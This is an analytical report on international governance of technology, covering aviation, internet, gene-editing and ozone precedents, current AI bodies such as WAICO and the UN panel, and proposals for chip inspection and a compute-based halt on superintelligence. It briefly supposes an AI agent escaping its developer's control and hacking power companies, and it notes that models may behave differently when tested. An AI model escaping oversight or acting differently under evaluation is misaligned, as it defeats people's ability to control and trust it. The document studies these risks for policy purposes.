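Shooting down an airliner is a very different kind of violation. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. In 2022 a Dutch court tried two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist in their absence and convicted them of murder. That year Australia and the Netherlands, which had lost many citizens, brought a separate case against Russia before ICAO's council.

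They relied on a rule that requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members adopted it in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. On 12 May 2025 the council found that Russia had broken the rule. This was the first time the council had decided the substance of a dispute between member states. Russia had walked out of the proceedings in 2024, and in September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice.

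The finding gave the families an official statement of Russia's responsibility and gave Australia and the Netherlands a stronger legal basis for demanding reparations. The Chicago Convention also lets ICAO's assembly suspend the voting rights of a state that defies a final decision. But the council cannot make Russia pay, hand over the convicted men or open its military records. Because governments rather than technical experts vote on the council, Russia could dismiss the outcome as political.

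Russia also had much less to lose by then. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western countries closed their airspace to its airlines and stopped supplying aircraft parts. Russia put hundreds of planes that belonged to foreign leasing companies on its own register, and ICAO published a safety warning about this. Threatening to cut off a state's access works poorly when other countries have already done so for different reasons.

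Democracies also resist liability when their armed forces are involved. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but did not accept legal responsibility. Aviation rules therefore seem to work well for safety, which nearly every government wants, but much less well when a state has used force.

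### Who runs internet addresses

When somebody types a web address, computers look up a matching number. They need one agreed list of the top-level endings, such as .com and .fr, or the same address could lead to different sites in different countries. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, has coordinated this list since 1998. Engineers, companies that sell addresses, civil society groups and ordinary users help make its policies and choose its board. Governments advise the board through a committee, and the board can reject the committee's unanimous advice only with a 60 per cent vote.

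In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), by contrast, companies can take part in the work, but only member states vote on treaties, and each has one vote. The ITU began in 1865 with rules for telegraphs and is now a UN agency that shares out radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

Russia, China and several Arab states have wanted the ITU, or governments generally, to have more control over the internet. They present this as a matter of sovereignty, though such control also makes it easier to censor and monitor citizens. The United States, most European countries and Japan have preferred ICANN. They fear that one-state-one-vote rules would help governments restrict speech, and American companies also do well under the current system.

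The dispute peaked at an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012. Russia and its allies proposed giving states equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, then withdrew the proposal. Eighty-nine states signed a milder treaty, but 55 did not, including the United States, Britain, Japan and India. Several democracies signed, including Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea, so states did not divide simply by regime type.

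Some of those democracies reasonably complained that ICANN worked under a contract with the US government, which let one country supervise a service that everyone needed. The complaint gained force in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely American agencies spied on internet users. The United States let the contract end in October 2016, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took over its role. ICANN is still subject to American law. In 2020 California's attorney general, over whom voters in Kenya or India have no influence, urged it to block the sale of the company that runs .org addresses to a private equity firm. ICANN blocked the sale two weeks later.

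ICANN's independence has also been useful. In 2022 Ukraine asked it to disable Russian addresses, and ICANN refused in order to keep the system neutral. Agreeing would have given Russia and China a strong reason to build a separate list. The ITU has not simply served autocracies. Later in 2022 its members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as its head over a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25.

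Both bodies succeed mostly at coordination, where every country gains from sharing one system of internet addresses or preventing interference between radio signals. ICANN does not have to stop anyone from doing something profitable, and it has no power over what governments block at home. It is therefore a weak precedent for an expert body that would have to stop a country from building a dangerous technology.

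### Gene editing from Asilomar to He Jiankui

Biologists tried to limit their own research before governments had made any rules. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to put off the most dangerous experiments.

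The pause held well, partly because few laboratories could do the work. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw money from laboratories that ignored them. It relaxed the guidelines as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also intervened, halting some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until a panel of local residents had examined it. The panel approved the work in 1977 with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that laypeople can judge a technical risk sensibly if they have time to study it.

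The Asilomar meeting did nothing to prevent military uses of genetic engineering. Soviet scientists attended while their government was expanding its secret biological weapons programme, which later used the technology.

By 2015 scientists could use a cheap technique called CRISPR to edit human embryos, making changes that later generations would inherit. The organisers of an international summit in Washington, whose hosts included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until doing so was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls after altering a gene in their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later.

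He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval. Chinese rules from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but set no serious penalty. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, and some told him to stop, but none went public. An American magazine broke the story after a reporter found documents in a Chinese register of medical trials. Professional disapproval had restrained researchers who valued their colleagues' good opinion, but He Jiankui expected the work to make him famous, and nobody with power over him was checking what he did.

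China's government acted forcefully once the news was out. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Since March 2021 Chinese criminal law has made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. The United States has no such criminal law, although Congress has stopped its drug regulator from considering clinical trials of this kind since 2015. China, an autocracy, adopted the stricter rule, but only after the harm was done, and his court trial was closed to the public.

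Rules elsewhere vary. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 106 countries they surveyed prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but a determined clinic needs only one country that allows it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up working on embryo editing, had looked at places such as the United Arab Emirates.

### Conditions for success, and how AI compares

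The ozone negotiators had few producers to deal with, and DuPont's decision alone affected a large part of the market. CFC-11 later became harder to control because small workshops could make and use it, and CRISPR made it possible for a single scientist to edit embryos. AI partly resembles the original ozone case. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, and anyone can copy a model whose weights are public. An agreement among today's leading developers might therefore work for a few years and then miss many of the people who could cause harm.

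Substitutes are a bigger difficulty. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. With AI, customers often want the dangerous ability itself, since a system that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. Safer designs may be good enough for many ordinary uses, but a government that wants a military or economic lead is unlikely to accept a weaker system. The leading country's interests therefore differ too. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, whereas a country that limits its own AI development may fear falling behind.

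Scientists can measure violations of the ozone treaty because CFC-11 spreads through the air and has few other sources. Training an AI model releases no such gas. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but an outsider cannot tell from their power use whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers. A limit on dangerous models is also harder to define than a limit on CFC-11, which is the same everywhere. People can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and the model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

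Countries that stay out of an agreement may be easier to penalize in AI than in some other technologies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips on a large scale, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. States that control this supply could limit it to countries that accept safety rules, much as the ozone treaty limited trade in CFCs. The treaty exempted outsiders that met its limits, which gave them a reason to change. China cannot get American restrictions on chip sales lifted by accepting safety rules, so the restrictions mainly give it a reason to build its own chips.

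Successful rules also have to keep up with the technology. The ozone treaty requires six months' notice of a proposed adjustment and normally another six months before it takes effect. Even this fast procedure takes about a year, which is quick for refrigerants but slow for AI. Governments could let an expert body change technical limits between meetings, but that would give it more power than the ozone panels have. ICAO's members accept frequent new standards partly because each can opt out, and an AI agreement that allowed this might lose the countries most tempted to exceed its limits.

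## AI agreements and organisations in operation

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI system a state or company may build. Governments have instead created a treaty on AI and human rights, a voluntary code for companies, a UN panel of scientists, a series of summits, a new organisation in Shanghai and a few understandings between the United States and China. Who can join each of these matters, because a limit on the most capable systems would need both the United States and China to take part.

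### Bodies that admit states by shared values

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. It came out of the Hiroshima process, named after the city where the G7's leaders had met that May. Under the code, companies should test their systems before and after release, publish the systems' limits and share information about incidents. Companies can file public reports on how they follow it with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and about twenty did so in the first round in 2025. No inspector checks the reports, and a company that files none faces no penalty.

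A network of government testing institutes does more technical work. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested models together, for example by comparing how well safeguards work in ten languages, including Farsi and Kiswahili. Any future limit on dangerous models would need agreed measurements of this kind, but the network cannot order a company to withhold a model.

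The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a binding treaty called the Framework Convention on AI. It requires governments to make sure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It therefore deals much better with software that wrongly denies somebody a benefit than with a model that could help design a weapon.

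Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the number of signatories to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May. In mid-2026 the convention was not yet in force. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. Once the convention is in force, countries that did not help to draft it can join if all the existing parties agree to invite them.

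Such an entry requirement does not guarantee that members will keep sharing the values. Georgia was among the first to sign, in September 2024. Its government has since jailed opposition leaders and many protesters, and in July 2026 it signed up to China's new organisation.

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest rules on advanced models. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply. The law applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, so a group of democracies can influence developers elsewhere without a treaty. But a company can avoid the law by not offering its model in the EU, and the EU has no authority over a model that a foreign army builds for itself.

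### A comparison of fifteen instruments

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen AI instruments, from the EU's law to an organisation that China proposed in July 2025. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team read each instrument's public documents and recorded who may join, how broad the membership is and how much formal structure it has. The structure score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

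They also scored how strongly each document emphasises certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combined five of these scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

A document that fully stresses all five principles scores 1, and one that stresses only rights and safety scores −2. The table shows nine of the fifteen.

| Instrument | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth, 0 to 1 | Structure, 0 to 5 |
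|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| UN panel and dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
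| African Union strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's proposed organisation | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no working international body was at once open to every state, free of any test of values and focused mainly on development. Only China's proposal and its 2023 declaration on AI governance combined all three features. They see a second centre of AI governance forming around sovereignty and development.

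The broad contrast between the Western bodies and the others is convincing, but the claim that no one else held China's position is weaker. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state and scores +1.0, half a point below China's 2023 declaration. A different judgement on a single principle would give them the same score. Guey and colleagues did not test whether other readers would assign the same scores, but they published the data so that others can check.

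The index also counts rights and safety toward the same end of its scale. A government that cares a great deal about preventing AI accidents but very little about free speech, as China's may, would score near the middle. This is a serious drawback for identifying states that might accept safety rules.

Another problem is that the study compares a proposal, China's organisation, with fourteen instruments that it classes as operating. A proposal can promise something to everyone because nobody has yet had to fund it or been outvoted. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that early declarations tend to be broader than mature law, and they tried to limit the problem by scoring structure separately from aims. But the organisation's founding agreement, which followed in July, a month after the study, provides for all five items in the structure score. That score could therefore rise from 1 to 5 before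 the organisation has any staff.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November the agreement had 38 signatories.

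SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's first 37 signatories. Eight of the original 29 have rulers who can lose office in reasonably free elections: Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Lesotho, Malaysia, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. The other 21 are autocracies. China, Cuba and Laos are single-party regimes, Oman is a monarchy, and Alexander Lukashenko has ruled Belarus since 1994. Serbia and Pakistan are among the close cases, since opposition parties there compete on very unequal terms. Of the eight that signed later, Dominica is the only clear democracy, and the others include Iran, Sudan and Vietnam.

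About half of the world's countries are democracies by V-Dem's count, so 29 countries chosen at random would include about 14 democracies. WAICO has clearly attracted a larger share of autocracies than a random selection would. But its founders are mostly developing countries, and many of them borrow from China or trade heavily with it, which may explain their interest better than their systems of government do.

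Its voting rules favour no single member. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that a council of all members decides by consensus if it can. If it can't, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and two thirds of all members must attend. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and if all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision. China would have no veto. If all 29 voted, the eight democracies could not block a decision alone, because that would take ten votes.

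These rules are more democratic than the governments of most WAICO members, but China may have more influence than the rules give it, because it hosts the organisation and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, considers it an open question whether members will shape WAICO's standards together or simply adopt China's.

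The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, which Magliveras sees as a weakness. With three members, two would be enough for a meeting, and if one of those two abstained, the other could decide alone. This situation is unlikely to last long if most signatories ratify. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China had become the first to approve the agreement, through the standing committee of its legislature.

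WAICO's member states will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if its council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. Company funding could matter for safety rules, because AI companies would have an interest in the standards.

One of WAICO's four purposes is to jointly address AI risks and promote safe and trustworthy AI, but only in civilian uses. Its functions are to match countries that need AI services with those that supply them, train people, align standards, support open-source software and cooperate with other organisations. None of these functions obliges a member to test a model, report an accident or admit an inspector. Magliveras thinks WAICO might later produce legally binding principles, which would go much further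 than anything its members have accepted so far.

China's early offers are mostly practical help. According to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These benefits are a good reason to join, and countries lose nothing by accepting them. Unlike payments from the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, they are not tied to any limits.

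The founding agreement allows a first check of three predictions by Guey and colleagues, all of which were fairly safe and proved right. They expected members to come mainly from developing countries, and most do, with none from the G7. They expected no political condition for joining, and the agreement opens WAICO to all states, although its council must approve each applicant. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly advanced democracies founded in 2020 on shared democratic values. Three of WAICO's 29 founders (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) had already joined that body.

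### The UN's scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025: a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, and a yearly dialogue between governments. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, wanted rules that respect sovereignty and wanted those countries to participate fully in shaping them. Denmark, speaking for the EU, expected the bodies to spread shared knowledge. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it.

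The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and most European countries voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach. Both governments that voted against had won free elections, and many of the world's autocracies voted in favour.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The *Preliminary Report* also describes a dilemma for governments, which need scientific evidence to regulate AI well but may miss their chance if they wait for conclusive findings. Rivals could easily dismiss scientific advice from a single country or company, so it is useful that the panel has members from every region. But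 the panel has no right to enter a laboratory, and much of what matters about the newest models is known only to the companies that build them. Its warning may also be too general to change what governments do, since a vague warning had little effect in the threshold game by Hurlstone and colleagues.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All governments could take part, as could companies, researchers and civil society groups. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. Estonia is a well-established democracy, whereas El Salvador's ruling party abolished presidential term limits in 2025. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the United States argued heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap open-source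 models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Neither position would limit the most capable systems. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

### Summits and American elections

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, signed its declaration. They agreed that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate, but accepted no specific obligations.

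| Summit | Signatories of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

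Companies made the most specific promises at the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China and the leading American developers, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own level.

The later summits focused less on catastrophic risk. The Paris text was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the New Delhi text was mainly about sharing the benefits. More countries signed as the commitments became less demanding, which is the trade-off between participation and depth that Barrett describes for climate treaties.

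Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 explains much of the change in the American position. In 2023 Joe Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. In June 2025 the administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which still tests models.

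The Council of Europe convention shows that a signature may count for little after an election. The United States signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, two months before its presidential election (Eunews, 2024), but has not ratified it. The United States had to wait before leaving the Paris climate accord, whereas a president who dislikes an unratified treaty can ignore it.

The United States signed the declaration in New Delhi, although Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the same summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing did not require a change of position, because the declaration was voluntary.

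Governments also change position for reasons other than elections. China signed at Bletchley Park, declined in Seoul and signed again in Paris, all under the same leader. Britain, which had started the summits, refused to sign in Paris because it thought the text contained too little on national security and practical governance. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and in July it reversed the decision. A foreign government trying to predict American policy has to allow for changes within a presidency as well as between presidencies.

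### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The talks under Trump developed in three steps in 2026:

1. **Beijing, May:** The two governments took up AI again. This opened the subject more than it settled anything, since TNW reported in mid-July that they were still preparing for their first official AI talks under Trump.
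2. **The White House, September:** They turned to a channel through which each could contact the other about an AI incident.
3. **Shenzhen, November:** The common ground was human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Trump also opposed global rules for the technology.

Trump opposed global rules, a position China does not share. WAICO is a Chinese initiative that the United States has not joined. The subjects the two governments share are narrow. Neither an incident channel nor a principle of human involvement limits what a model can do or lets one side inspect the other.

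An incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose an American AI agent escapes its developer's control and starts hacking Chinese power companies. China might think the United States was attacking it, so the United States would have a strong reason to explain quickly. Both sides would benefit from an honest explanation, so the channel would solve this coordination problem without enforcement. The channel would help much less if a laboratory discovered a dangerous flaw that nobody abroad had noticed, because reporting the flaw would reveal a weakness to a rival.

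A channel works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. The governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident and whether to report one before they understand it.

Human involvement is even harder to check. An outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer or a program chose the target. An officer's approval may also mean little, because someone who approves 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to question the software's recommendation. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information the officer must have, and armies are unlikely to show each other the records needed to check this.

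Biden and Xi discussed human control in 2024, and Trump and Xi's governments returned to it in 2026, even though Trump had rejected much of Biden's other AI policy. Both countries would suffer if software started a war by mistake, so each has a reason to prevent one even if it distrusts the other's political system. This is a reason to expect good intentions, but it doesn't show that either army has changed its practice.

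### Regime type and rivalry as explanations

Membership of the Western AI bodies and WAICO partly follows the divide between democracies and autocracies, but there are many exceptions. Kenya helped to found both the network of testing institutes and WAICO. India, the largest developing democracy and a rival of China, has stayed out of WAICO even though it belongs to BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes China.

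The United States doesn't limit its AI partnerships to democracies. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both autocratic monarchies, joined the following month, and India joined in February 2026. The Gulf monarchies have money and energy, and they want American chips. Governments seem to choose partners largely based on their needs and which countries they fear.

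Rivalry also explains why the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, commit to so little. In February 2026, at a summit in Spain on military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, and both the United States and China declined. Each fears being the only one to hold back. A change of regime in either country might reduce the mistrust, but each would still give up a military advantage by holding back.

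Regime type has more influence on how states enter and leave commitments. The EU took 20 months to ratify the Council of Europe convention after signing it, while China approved the WAICO agreement less than four months after the ceremony in Shanghai. China's legislature almost never rejects what the leadership proposes, so its approval is weak evidence of wide support for the commitment. The European Parliament passed the convention easily despite 101 votes against it, which makes a sudden reversal less likely. The two agreements aren't fully comparable, however, because the convention imposes legal duties and WAICO mainly offers services.

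American reversals since 2024 support the argument that elections can make promises short-lived, at least when a president makes them alone. They do not show that autocracies are better partners. China has stayed in the arrangements it joined, but none of these has yet required either China or the United States to give up a profitable or militarily useful AI system.

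## Proposed AI agreements and what they require of member states

Existing AI agreements require little of the states that can build the most capable systems. The table compares six proposals for stricter ones. None has taken effect, and some do not specify who would make decisions.

| Proposal | Who would belong | Who would decide | What violators or outsiders would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Probably the United States and its allies | Not specified | Loss of advanced chips, through the chip agreement |
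| Chip agreement | Chip-supplying states, and buyers that accept inspection | The supplying states | No more advanced chips |
| Democratic "entente" | Democracies, then states that support them | Not specified | No chips, and a militarily superior coalition |
| Allied partnership | The United States, allied democracies and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | Little or no access to the newest chips |
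| Halt on superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, each with a veto | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| UN platform | All UN members | Member states, under a General Assembly mandate | A worse reputation |

### An inspection agency and a chip agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national rules that would require companies to report very large training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect the models from theft and let independent testers examine them. An international agency would turn these rules into common standards, check that member states follow them and help more countries use AI. The IAEA has the same three tasks for nuclear energy. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the existing network of testing institutes, rely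 on remote checks at first and later send inspectors to the largest data centres.

Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software, which is much harder to control than uranium. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for training, which takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. The agency would therefore concentrate on training, as nuclear inspectors do on enrichment plants.

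The chip agreement would give states a reason to admit the inspectors. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to states that accept safeguards. Similarly, chip-supplying states would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. Few suppliers would have to agree, because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the main nuclear goods under export control. The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind.

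A buyer would have to meet safety standards but would not have to hold elections, so the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could qualify. Belfield thinks China probably would not join the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of spying. The plan also depends on five democracies continuing to turn down profitable sales. The United States dropped its restriction on H20 sales to China within months, so a government that didn't want inspectors might reasonably wait for the restrictions to be lifted.

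The agreement could look like an attempt by the countries that have the chips to hold back other countries, a complaint many states make about the nuclear treaty. Belfield replies that American export controls already deny China the best chips whatever China does, while his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This is an improvement only if the United States would sell to a rival that complied. Chinese developers already run some models on Chinese chips, so the offer will probably become less valuable with time.

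### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should aim for a clear lead in powerful AI. Members of this "entente" would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing. Amodei did not set out voting rules or inspections, and his company would gain from a policy of rapid development.

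Belfield's allied partnership is a more detailed plan of this kind. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pay for shared data centres and train the most advanced models there. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and get limited access, though that programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Chipmakers could eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership, which would leave perhaps one project at the frontier instead of about four.

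He ranks the partnership above both a private project and a purely American one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second for security and last for feasibility. He presents these rankings as his own judgements and a contribution to a debate. His best argument is that a president could secretly order a national project to prepare a surprise attack, but would find it hard to persuade several allies and companies to do the same without anyone leaking the plan.

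Both plans assume that democracies will restrain themselves and one another. But in the partnership, the US government would make the decisions and the data centres would be on American soil. Allies could complain or leave, but they could not take the chips with them, so they would have less influence once they had paid. They could still withhold future supplies, and Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories would be very hard to replace. However, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea might not dare to do this because they depend on American military protection.

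The Manhattan Project also gives some reason to doubt self-restraint. During the Second World War, American officials hid part of the project's funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. Britain and Canada contributed scientists and research, but after the war the United States shut them out of decisions about the bomb. Belfield expects an AI partnership to be more open because it would need public money and willing companies, and he recommends oversight by Congress and the courts. He accepts that the strict secrecy needed to stop spies would make this oversight harder.

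A joint project could also admit rivals. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that a single international institution develop the most advanced AI while its members banned such work everywhere else. People often compare a joint project to CERN, the European physics laboratory, or to the International Space Station, which Russia and the United States run together. Members would have to trust one another's scientists with the technology, whatever governments those scientists served. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because a stolen model would be far more useful to an army than data from a particle collider. A single global project would remove the reason to race, but that benefit depends on detecting secret projects elsewhere.

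### A halt led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping progress towards AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, and think that such AI could kill everyone if developers built it with anything like present methods.

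The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations developers use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about three times that many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², no approval is necessary.

Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could improve them with more than 10²³ further operations. The draft also restricts research on better training methods and faster chips. Without these restrictions, Scher and colleagues argue, progress would continue within the limits. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Some later estimates are higher.

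A council of the United States and China would govern the agreement and could admit other members. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the director could tighten the limits immediately, but for only thirty days without the council's approval. If a country broke the rules, the council could demand more monitoring, make it give up chips, or call for sanctions. Members could go further and disrupt a dangerous project, even in a country that had never joined.

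The draft agreement would require the same of democracies and autocracies because it relies on verification instead of trust. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and propose starting with smaller steps. Waiting makes verification harder, however. They warned that once AI systems could do much of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. AI contributed little to that research when they wrote, but it now does a growing share at the leading companies, so this additional monitoring is probably already necessary.

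### Counting and inspecting chips

A chip agreement or a halt would have to begin with an inventory of chips. Factories could give each new chip an identity number, and sellers could report every transfer. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips already sold are harder to find. Governments could search sales records, look for unusual electricity use, interview people who build data centres and compare the results with satellite images. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and to move them into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

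Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded request and timing the response. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. Inspectors could also check what chips are doing by examining the cables between them. Training usually requires much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables make large-scale training impractical. Current chips are not secure enough for inspectors to rely on remote checks alone, and better ones might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to the buildings that house the chips.

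The table shows why continuous access matters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and the other times in the table follow from that figure. Belfield treats 10²⁶ operations as the size of a frontier training run.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations | How easily others could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
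| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps with great difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | The draft doesn't require monitoring |

An annual visit to a large data centre would be almost useless, because its owner could break the limit in an afternoon. Small errors in the chip inventory would also matter. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of ten million AI chips, those 100,000 chips could complete a frontier training run in under two weeks, provided somebody could gather them in one place unnoticed.

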